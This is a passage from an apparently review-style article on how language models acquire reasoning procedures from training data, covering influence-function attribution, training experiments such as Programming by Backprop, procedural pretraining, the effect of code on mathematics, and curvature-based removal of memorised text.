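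The results also don't show what the removed examples had in common. Accuracy would fall whether the model had learned from them how to subtract or how to give its answers in the expected form.

### Looking for data with a known property

To test influence rankings, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and split the training text into sentences with it and sentences without it. They then trained one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. If the first model passed a test item and the second failed it, the sentences with the property accounted for the difference, and an influence ranking for that item should put them near the top.

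The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Removal worked well for most of the grammar. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ranking scored each training sentence by its influence on the right version of a sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus its influence on the wrong version ("The boy hurt herself"), which cancels whatever the two versions share. The share of the top ten training sentences that had the relevant property reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A keyword search reached 100% for the reflexive pronouns.

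The best result, 86%, was for the pattern "There are few cars". Removal damaged the larger models least on this pattern, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences. The ranking test included only the items that the second model failed, so the 86% describes the minority of cases where removal mattered.

Influence scores were worse at finding relevant sentences for facts. In the models trained on openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and in the Wikipedia model at most 26% did. These rates are poor for tracing where a model learned something, but they are far above chance, since there were only a few dozen or a few hundred relevant sentences among five million others.

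The facts were also hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model answered about 660 of these facts correctly, and the filtered model still got roughly 60% of those right, missing 261. The filter must have missed some sentences that used other names. The multiple-choice format also lets a model guess from associations like those Chang and colleagues suspected, and 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the two names.

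Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Among the sentences with the property, about 30% of those supporting one negative-context word contained a different one. A sentence with "anymore", for instance, might support "at all". For reflexives, the figure was below 3%. Some patterns therefore drew support from sentences with different words, as a procedure should from examples with different numbers, while others hardly did.

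Sindlinger and colleagues found that ranking by the correct sentence alone, without the contrast, was not enough for reflexives and negative-context words. In the Cohere study, Ruis and colleagues used no contrast and scored only the answer the model wrote, including its layout and stock phrases. They could have scored the same working with −1 and with +1 as the result and subtracted one score from the other, which would have removed most of the layout's contribution.

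### What a missing answer is worth

A rough calculation shows how much these results weaken the Cohere study's argument from the low rank of stored sums. Suppose the model recalled a step in each arithmetic question, and that 35% of the time, the best rate Sindlinger and colleagues found for facts, influence functions ranked a page with that step near the top. A single miss would then be weak evidence against recall, but ten independent misses would have a probability of 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents for each question, where a stored step is much more likely to appear than in the top ten.

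The argument is weakest in assuming that the misses are independent. If something about short sums keeps their influence scores low, the method will miss all ten for the same reason, and ten misses will be no more informative than one. This might happen with sums that the model learned early. The argument therefore needs evidence that influence scores can detect single sums when a model depends on them.

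### Scores taken while a model learns arithmetic

Lee and colleagues come closest to providing it. They trained small models on web text and four families of synthetic arithmetic, then tested them on 200 problems that require adding before multiplying, an order missing from the training text. One problem, for example, starts with 7, adds 45 and multiplies by 3 to get 156. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200, and models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

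Holding out an order of operations rules out recall of whole answers, but the model could still recall each step, because starting values up to 2,999 and multipliers from 2 to 12 give only about 33,000 products to store. The model did show some ability beyond those products. It got 95 of 200 single multiplications of four-digit numbers right, though only 49 of them fell within the range it had trained on. It got none right with five-digit numbers.

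Lee and colleagues scored the training text with MAGIC, a method that works backwards through every update of a training run and computes exactly how fast the loss on a test problem changes with the weight of each 512-token block. MAGIC does not approximate the Hessian or assume that training has finished. Its scores describe a single run, with that run's random start and order of data.

They checked the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained the model many times from the same starting point, each time leaving out a random subset of blocks, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. An LDS of 1 means the predicted and actual changes rank in the same order, and 0 is what chance would give.

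MAGIC failed over a whole training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies that quantity by about 10⁵³, more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, though each was calculated from only 12 subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

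Short stretches of training gave very different results. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues scored 100 steps starting from each of four points in its training.

| Problems solved at the starting point, out of 200 | LDS | Typical change in loss from removing 1% of blocks | The same, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.00027 | 0.1% |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.00023 | 0.2% |
| 89 | 0.99 | 0.00008 | 1.1% |
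| 174 | 0.99 | 0.000006 | 1.1% |

With the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also seemed to lower the LDS. The number of steps and the batch size changed together in these tests, so Lee and colleagues do not say which matters more.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain why attribution should become less accurate over longer training runs. Methods that follow a training run approximate the effect of a small change as linear at every step. Each step adds a small error, and these errors are larger at higher learning rates and accumulate over the run. Most of these methods also assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation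 between predicted effects and those of actually removing data from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. MAGIC already follows the real optimiser, so accumulated error is the likelier reason for its failure over a whole run.

Lee and colleagues also tried a simple product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, even though its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. A ranking can therefore look relevant and still fail to predict what happens when the data changes. This weakens part of Ruis and colleagues' defence of their rankings, which is that the top documents are clearly relevant to the questions. The failure may not extend to the Cohere scores, because they use EK-FAC, which includes the curvature that the simple product leaves out. Lee and colleagues did not test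 EK-FAC.

Lee and colleagues found an excess of single sums at both ends of the ranking, using scores that passed the retraining check, so attribution can detect sums while a model is learning from them. By the last of the four starting points, the excess had shrunk, and the typical effect of removing blocks was 44 times smaller than at the first. This fits the suspicion that sums learned early have little effect on scores computed from the final parameters, as the Cohere study's were.

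The rankings of individual blocks, unlike the pattern for whole families, did not carry over between runs. Even within a single run, the rankings for different test problems had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42, although every problem required the same two operations in the same format. The average correlation of 0.32 among the 7B Cohere model's slope questions falls within that range. A correlation this modest is therefore no reason to doubt that the slope questions share a procedure, but it doesn't show that they do.

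When Lee and colleagues deleted whole families of training data, the model trained without worked examples solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. But only worked examples share the test's format, so removing them may have deprived the model of the format rather than the arithmetic. The drop to 0 suggests this, because these runs started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, and the model stopped solving them while still training on the same operations in other forms. The ability was also closely tied to format on another set of problems, where the arithmetic-trained models scored up to 99% in some notations but at most 2% in ordinary English.

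The single sums provide cleaner evidence, because deleting them lowered the average to 126 even though they have neither the test's format nor two operations in a row. The model evidently learned something from isolated sums that it could use in a longer calculation.

An influence score that covers only a short, late window of training misses what earlier data contributed. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, neither containing any arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems, and the other solved 26. But when they removed the code traces from the arithmetic stage, accuracy fell no more than it did with random deletion. Code pretraining made the model quicker to learn arithmetic, but code added little during the arithmetic stage.

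### Which claims about the Cohere models survive

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates five questions that studies of training data tend to conflate, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The questions are which data contributed to a behaviour, what might explain the contribution, whether the explanation predicts new outcomes, whether changing the data would help, and how the data shaped the model's computation.

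The Cohere study's conclusions about which data contributed hold up reasonably well, if "contributed" means that the finished model is sensitive to the documents. Its claims about kinds of document are the safest. Many of the same documents, including pages that show how to find a slope, influence the model's answers to different slope questions. The exact rank of any one page deserves little weight, and so does the finding that the two models relied on almost entirely different documents.

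The contrast between facts and reasoning also still holds, because Ruis and colleagues applied the same method to both. But none of the tests rules out the possibility that influence functions work especially poorly for arithmetic that a model learned early.

The evidence is weaker for their explanation that the influential documents share a procedure. Matlin and colleagues point out that a readable label for a group of documents is only a hypothesis, since shared words, layout or source could produce the same scores. They describe a study by Zachary Coalson and colleagues of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Once Coalson and colleagues separated these and suppressed particular tokens during pretraining,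 toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Nobody has done the equivalent for slopes, which would mean separating the tokens that contain the calculation from those that merely introduce it.

Scores correlate between slope questions, so a document's score for one question helps to predict its score for another. But Matlin and colleagues warn that predicting an attribution score is different from predicting what will happen when the training data changes. Scores that are wrong in the same way for all 20 questions will still correlate.

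Influence scores don't directly measure how a model computes its answer. The rankings could be the same whether the model subtracts or inserts memorized differences into a learned template, so telling these apart requires looking inside the model.

The practical advice is to concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures, perhaps including code. The DROP and RACE results show that removing influential fine-tuning examples harms performance, but they don't show that adding procedural text to pretraining improves it. Adding more of the data that helped a model earlier in training may also be redundant later, as code was in the arithmetic stage of Lee and colleagues' experiment. Testing the advice requires changing what a model trains on and measuring what it can then do.

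## Training experiments that supply a procedure and test its use

In a training experiment, researchers choose which procedures to put into the training data and test the model on cases they held back. They can also train a comparison model without the added text to measure the text's effect instead of estimating it. These experiments are less realistic than ordinary training, because text written for an experiment is much tidier than the web, and most of them use small models or briefly fine-tune a finished one.

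### Learning a program from its source code

Some of the pages that influenced the Cohere models' slope answers contained code for calculating a slope. Such code states a procedure without necessarily showing it applied to any numbers. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Laura Ruis, tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from such a statement alone.

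The researchers generated 1,000 short Python functions by randomly combining loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave them invented names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value of the result, so an input of −3 gives 6. The main experiments used 200 functions. For 100 "demonstrated" functions, the training data contained the source code and 30 worked examples, which were word problems with an input and the correct output. For the other 100 "undemonstrated" functions, it contained only the code. The model was then tested on word problems about the undemonstrated functions, with no code in the prompt.

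Training on source code rewards a model for predicting the code, but nothing in that objective rewards it for working out what the code does. The model has to learn the connection from the demonstrated functions, and Cook and colleagues tried two ways of arranging this:

- In the proactive order, the model trains on the code and worked examples of the demonstrated functions, and then on the code of the undemonstrated ones.
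- In the retroactive order, it trains on the code of all 200 functions, and then on the worked examples of the demonstrated ones.

A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, trained in the proactive order, gave the right output for undemonstrated functions 37% of the time. Its accuracy was zero before training and low or negligible after either stage alone. These comparisons show that the model could not guess the outputs just from learning what such problems and their answers look like, or use the code just from having read it.

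Training in separate stages is more efficient but may not be essential. Cook and colleagues mixed all the data into one stage for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy approached that of the proactive order once the code of each undemonstrated function appeared often enough, with varied introductions. They suggest that early training on code is wasted in a single stage because the model doesn't yet know how code relates to outputs.

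Recalling stored outputs can't explain the 37%, since the training data contained no outputs for these functions. But the model might still be retrieving the function's source code, reciting it from memory in its reasoning trace and then working through it line by line, as it would with code in the prompt. In that case the model would be recalling the program as stored text and applying a general procedure for running Python that it had learned in pretraining.

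This explanation is less convincing when the model answers without a reasoning trace. The larger models still got some outputs right, though fewer than with a trace, so they must have carried out several operations internally. But the experiment doesn't show whether the parameters hold something like the text of the function or something more like a skill.

Under either arrangement, the models were less reliable than when they had the code in the prompt. In the retroactive order, a model that learned from the worked examples through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate given solutions, at first memorised the demonstrated functions and improved slowly on the others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, improved performance on the undemonstrated functions faster and further.

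### Prose, combinations and other kinds of rule

To compare code with prose, Cook and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each function in English. The models learned better from the code, although the difference was smaller for larger models. This may be because English descriptions can be ambiguous and wordy, or because the models had more practice in reasoning from code. The researchers also varied the text around the code, using 20 different templates to introduce the functions, and found this variation essential.

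The same study also tested whether a model could combine functions it had learned separately. For example, the function Blorp applies Snurg to a number and then applies Zibble to the result. With a reasoning trace, the models could run some of these combinations. Without one, GPT-4o had some success and the smaller models failed. The training data also included worked examples of other combinations, so the models had already seen how a combined function behaves. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they can compose functions, which multi-step problems require.

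Three further tests used less artificial programs or different kinds of rules. In one, the researchers took 702 programming problems and their solutions from the website Leetcode, and demonstrated 500 of them. The proactive order again gave the best results on the undemonstrated problems, but the retroactive order was no better than training on the worked examples alone. The models also did well on the undemonstrated problems before any extra training, presumably because their pretraining data included similar programs. The invented functions therefore provide clearer evidence that a model learned a procedure from its code.

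In another test, GPT-4o learned three invented ciphers that modify well-known ones. All the demonstrated programs were Leetcode problems, so the model had to apply what it had learned about one kind of program to another. For comparison, the researchers trained it on worked examples in which some shifts were much more common than others, as they are on the web, where shifting each letter 13 places is popular. Accuracy then varied with the shift. It was steadier when the model trained on the cipher's code, and best when it trained on both the code and the examples. A stated rule can therefore correct some of the bias that uneven examples introduce. This is useful because language models are known to do poorly on rare shifts.

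The last test replaced programs with 200 artificial grammars. Each grammar is a short list of rules, such as the order of subject, verb and object, and whether adjectives come before nouns. Training included example sentences for half the grammars and only the rules for the rest. The models then had to write sentences in a named grammar, without a reasoning trace, and a parser checked whether the sentences followed the rules. After the full proactive training, the models did far better than random strings of words, but after either stage alone they did about as well as random strings. Learning from stated rules is therefore not limited to Python, but it may not extend to most textbooks, which are less explicit than programs or formal grammars.

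### What one description is worth

*Programming by Backprop* compared two ways of teaching a model a new invented function after the same first stage of training. The model learned the function either from its source code or from worked examples. The code worked as well as up to 100 examples, which is the basis for the paper's subtitle, that an instruction is worth 100 examples.

The figure excludes the first stage, which used 3,000 worked examples (30 for each of 100 functions). If each later description replaces 100 examples, the method makes up for those 3,000 after about 30 new functions. Providing the 100 examples would therefore take less data for a single function, but descriptions would save a great deal of data for a developer who wants a model to learn thousands of procedures.

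This result is the most direct support so far for the suggestion by Ruis and colleagues that pretraining data need not cover every case of a task. However, the model needs enough demonstrated procedures to learn how descriptions relate to behaviour. Ordinary training text probably provides some of these demonstrations, since textbooks and programming sites often give a rule together with examples. But the experiment fine-tuned models that could already read Python, so it does not show how much of this learning happens in pretraining.

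Cook and colleagues also warn that if a model can learn a behaviour from a description, instructions in its training data could lead to behaviour that its developers didn't intend, so developers need to select and filter the data carefully. A filter that removes only examples of an unwanted behaviour might miss a text that explains how to do it. The low accuracy limits this risk for now, and the experiments involved only harmless functions, ciphers and grammars. But accuracy rose with model size and with the number of demonstrated functions, so larger models may learn more from such texts.

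### Word problems in an ordinary pretraining run

Measuring how much a model learns from demonstrations scattered through pretraining requires pretraining a model, which is expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, therefore combined ten experiments in one training run. They trained an OLMo 2 model in the 1-billion-parameter class from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments together changed 1.8% of the data. In their tests, the experiments hardly affected one another.

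For the experiment on reasoning, the researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data with 500,000 computer-generated word problems, each with a solution of at most ten steps. The problems describe invented quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of bones of a certain kind in each owl. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 6 + 20 gives 3. With 23 possible answers, a random guess is right 4.3% of the time. They made sure that no solution to a test problem appeared in the training problems. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of the standard OLMo 2 model, which did not train on these problems.

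| Steps in the solution | With the added problems (%) | Standard model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 11 (longer than any in training) | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| 12 (longer than any in training) | 6.4 | 2.6 |

A tiny share of the training data thus had a large effect on new problems, at least on those with short solutions. The model can't have recalled whole solutions. It could have memorised the arithmetic in every step, because there are only 23 × 23 = 529 pairs of numbers to add, but it could not have memorised which quantities to combine, or in what order, for a problem nobody had posed before.

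There is real but slight evidence that the model can produce solutions longer than any in training. It scored 7.2% on 11-step problems and 6.4% on 12-step ones. With about 8,000 test problems at each length, these scores are too far above the 4.3% expected from guessing to be luck. After allowing for guesses, though, the model solved only about 3% and 2% of the problems, respectively. Bordt and Pawelczyk say its success is not due to shortcuts and give an 11-step problem that it solved with no unnecessary steps, but one example isn't enough to show that.

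Accuracy was already down to 9.1% at ten steps, the limit of the training data, and it fell less from ten steps to eleven than it had between shorter lengths. The model struggled with long solutions whether or not training had covered their length. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model that solves 51.5% of five-step problems should solve about 27% of ten-step ones, roughly three times as many as it did. Longer problems must therefore be harder for some reason besides the number of steps, perhaps because the model has more quantities to keep track of.

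Model size mattered too. A version with 2.7 billion parameters did better, while one with 179 million did poorly even on one-step problems, despite training on the same 500,000 examples.

In one of two experiments on recall in the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers into the training data. Four repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. A few stray copies of a test question may therefore have little effect on the accuracy of a model this size, at least when they are spread over a long training run.

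In the other, they took 1,000 passages that an earlier model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model. The new model still completed 74.4% of them exactly. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text, and similar versions presumably remained in the data. Exact wording therefore doesn't prove that a model is copying a passage it has seen. This is another reason to be cautious about tools that match a model's output with its training text.

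### Whether combined skills appear after their parts

If a model solves multi-step problems by combining simpler skills, it should acquire those skills first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They did not change the training data, so their study is observational rather than an experiment like the others.

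The study used 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word into capitals, and their composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". A skill counted as learned at the first saved copy of the model whose accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite skill appeared no earlier than either component. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved giving the first letter of a word. The 54 include ties, which were probably common because each model had only about 20 saved copies.

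If models apply one skill after the other, a fixed accuracy threshold would produce much of this pattern. Suppose a model gets each component right 85% of the time and the errors are independent. It will get the composite right about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so with a threshold of 80%, both components count as learned and the composite does not. But composites might also come later because they are rarer in the training text or harder for some unrelated reason. To show that one skill depends on another, researchers would have to remove the text that teaches the component and see whether the composite still appears.

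Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 between two models from the same project, one trained mostly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code. The agreement was considerably weaker when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as having appeared once a model reached a given share of its own best score.

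They also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would develop, using its progress on tasks that it represents internally in a similar way. The average error was 13.5 percentage points larger when they used only simple tasks than when they included other composite tasks. Knowing when a model learns the parts is evidently not enough to predict when it will combine them. This agrees with the poor results on combined functions in *Programming by Backprop*.

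### Training on brackets before language

The experiments so far taught a procedure and tested it on the same kind of problem. In *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), the model first trains briefly on data with no subject matter, before its main training. A simple program generates this data, for instance by writing strings of correctly nested brackets such as ([{}]), copying a random sequence, or listing what remains on a stack after items have been added and removed. The data contains no explanations, so the model has to work out the program's rule from the examples.

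In the first tests, the researchers trained tiny two-layer models on abstract data and then on a recall task, in which the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one of them. Models that started the recall task from random parameters reached 11% accuracy, while models first trained on nested brackets reached 98%.

This gain came from the structure of the data. Shuffling the symbols in the most useful kind of data brought accuracy back to about 10%. Training on brackets that all close but don't have to be nested gave at most 19% accuracy. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, an earlier short paper by the same group, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest that matching brackets teaches the model to recall something from earlier in the sequence. They say they have no basic explanation of why one kind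 of data helps and another doesn't.

To find out which layers account for the gain, both papers transferred only some of the trained layers and reset the others to random values before training on the recall task. The table gives the accuracy on that task.

| Abstract data | All layers (%) | Attention layers only (%) | Feed-forward layers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (four kinds) | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
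| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Tracking a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |

For copying, reversing and stacks, the attention layers hold what the recall task needs, and the feed-forward layers seem to interfere. For brackets, neither kind of layer is enough alone, possibly because transferring the whole model can also preserve how it represents positions in a sequence, which the partial transfers reset. The bracket strings were 128 symbols long, which covers the 61 symbols of the recall task, while the copied sequences were much shorter.

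Shinnick and colleagues then combined the attention layers from a model trained to remove repeated symbols with the feed-forward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. After further training on each task, the combined model scored 94% on recall, compared with 11% for models that started from random parameters. The corresponding scores were 80% versus 59% on addition, 83% versus 76% on addition with the digits reversed, and 99% versus 83% on sorting.

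The models learn something more basic from the abstract data than a procedure for a task. They can't learn to find a slope from strings of brackets, but they can develop a mechanism for looking back to a matching item, which many procedures need. The mechanism is also quite specific, since the same nested brackets that greatly improved recall lowered accuracy on reversed addition from 76% to 36%. The abstract data only made the recall task easier to learn, and the models still needed millions of examples of the task itself.

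Jiang and colleagues then tried the method on models of more ordinary size, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their abstract data came from simple operations on sequences, such as sorting and removing duplicates. For models of about 124 million parameters, this data amounted to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the main training text. Those models needed only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much informal mathematics to predict text as well as models trained without the abstract data. The reduction was smaller at 1.3 billion parameters, where the model needed 66% as much web text and 75% as much code.

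These figures are for text prediction. The effect on reasoning tests was much smaller, with accuracy rising from 37.3% to 38.2% on a set of easy science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on a test of common sense. The results are good evidence that abstract data makes training more efficient, but not that it makes a model much better at reasoning.

In these larger models, the attention layers accounted for most of the gain on pure code, and the feed-forward layers for most of the gain on natural language. For text that combined the two, such as code with comments, the gain was largest with both kinds of layer. The Cohere study left out the attention layers, so it may have missed part of what its models learned from code and mathematics.

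### Whether code teaches reasoning

Code is the most common structured text in real training data, and many developers believe that it improves reasoning in general. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues reported in *To Code, or Not to Code?* that including code in pretraining improved natural-language reasoning, and that a mixture with about 25% code gave the best overall results. The large share of code among the influential documents in the Cohere study also seemed to suggest that code helps reasoning.

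Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a training collection of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, with comments and explanations removed, from pages that mix code with ordinary language. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs. Both versions included the mixed pages, and the models trained without the programs saw more of everything else to keep the total amount of training equal.

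Removing the programs made the models much worse at programming, but the model trained with programs scored on average 14% lower on mathematics than the model trained without them. The difference was negligible on the school-level word problems in GSM8K, but it was 23% on the competition problems in MATH and 47% on the still harder ones in OlympiadBench.

Detailed results for four other models, in the paper's appendix, are less consistent. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks, and two are ordinary dense models. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

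| Model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without code | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

All four models did worse on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, when their training included code, though differences of about three points could be due to chance. On OlympiadBench, all four did better with code, which contradicts the main result. Overall mathematics scores were between one and five points higher without code. The appendix gives the two mixture-of-experts models identical averages in four of its five categories, although their scores on the individual tests differ, so some of those averages must be wrong. The evidence supports the conclusion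 that standalone code does not generally help mathematical reasoning, but it is too inconsistent to show that code seriously harms performance on the hardest mathematics.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different definitions of code. According to Zhao and colleagues, Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as Markdown and HTML as code, and much of that is ordinary web text with some structure. If the benefit comes from pages that explain a calculation alongside the code, an experiment will show it only if those pages are in one version of the training data and not the other. Zhao and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it directly by removing the mixed pages and keeping the programs.

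The result also depends on what replaces the code. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model without programs trained on more mathematics, so the comparison shows that a model learns less mathematics per token from standalone programs than from the text that replaced them. Programs could still be more useful than the poor-quality web text that another developer might use instead.

Another experiment supports the idea that worked steps matter more than code itself. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to find mathematical texts laid out like code, with explicit stages, indentation and often a check at the end. One example is a solution to the problem of finding the whole numbers n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. It first shows that n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n² + n + 1, then replaces n⁵ with n² and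 continues with the much smaller expression 2n² + 1.

They then replaced some of the mathematical training text with texts of this kind, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench, fell by 6% on GSM8K, and hardly changed for programming. The selected texts were also longer than typical MATH solutions (an average length of 2,821 versus 531) and contained more steps, so the gain may come from fuller explanations rather than the layout.

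This fits the Cohere results better than the claim that code teaches reasoning. StackExchange stood out most among the sources in those results. People there typically post code and explain what it does, and Zhao and colleagues would class most such pages as mixed text. *Programming by Backprop* also fits, because source code taught its model new functions only when the training data also showed how other programs behave. A page that explains a program and runs it on an example gives the model both a procedure and a demonstration of its use, whereas a standalone program gives only the procedure.

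The timing of the code may also matter. Zhao and colleagues compared models only after training on a single mixture, so their results don't rule out that early training on code helps a model learn mathematics later. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, early training on code did help models learn arithmetic.

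## What the weights and circuits show

Training experiments can show that a text helped a model solve new problems, but not how the model gets from 47 − 28 to 19. It might use one general procedure for subtraction, many narrow rules, or a table of stored results. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's parameters and its internal activity as it produces an answer.

### Removing directions that few texts use

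Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised text by measuring the curvature of the loss. A small change to the parameters in the wrong direction stops the model from reproducing a memorised passage word for word, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in that direction. But different passages depend on different directions, so the curvature in each of these directions is low when averaged over many texts.

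Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that the model uses for every text, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average curvature of 5. Directions with low average curvature should therefore contain most of what the model uses only for particular passages.

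To test this, Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a model with open training data. They ran it on about 20 million tokens of training text and used K-FAC to find the main patterns in the inputs to each feed-forward weight matrix and in the gradients at its output. Each pairing of an input pattern with a gradient pattern is one direction in the matrix, and the product of the two patterns' strengths is the average curvature along that direction.

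The researchers rewrote each matrix as a sum of these directions and ranked them by curvature. They kept the highest-ranked directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. The table gives the percentage of items the model got right before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
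|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| The same trivia with a source text in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Long arithmetic expressions | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
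| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |

Arithmetic fell at least as much as factual recall, while logic and reading from a supplied text survived. General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because another method for removing memorised text hurt the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly more than this edit did, but left its GSM8K score at 61.0%.

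Some of the surviving logic scores are weak evidence because they are close to chance. On a test of tracking three shuffled objects, the model went from 34.8% to 37.2%, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The two logic tests in the table are better evidence because the model scored well above chance on both.

### Whether the sums or the set-up fail

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps in the same words and got the same two products, but added the three numbers incorrectly and got 220.

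Merullo and colleagues say that not all of the edited model's answers were this close to the originals, but they don't report how many of the wrong ones were. The overall scores also don't show whether the model got worse at calculating or at choosing the steps. If a typical problem needs three calculations, a model that does each one 87% as reliably as before will solve 66% as many problems (0.87³), which matches the result. A similar loss of reliability in choosing the steps would produce the same score.

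The model kept an even smaller share of its score on the long expressions, which require much less setting up than a word problem about sheep. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at 26%. These results suggest that calculation suffered most, though the edit may also have damaged the model's ability to set up problems.

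It's less clear that the model had memorised its sums. Average curvature reflects how much the sampled text depends on a direction, and most text contains no addition, so a general algorithm for adding would also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues accept that the directions they removed could contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of narrow patterns.

Their results for facts suggest a way to investigate this. After the edit, accuracy hardly fell on the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on the least common, such as a company's chief executive. If the model stores sums like facts, accuracy should fall much less on a common sum such as 5 − 3 than on a rare one such as 74 − 93. If it uses a general subtraction procedure, there is less reason to expect a gap between sums of similar difficulty.

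### Many partial rules for one subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, solve single arithmetic problems. They used activation patching to locate the components involved. For example, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and on an unrelated problem, copied one component's activity from the second run into the first, and measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the two answers.

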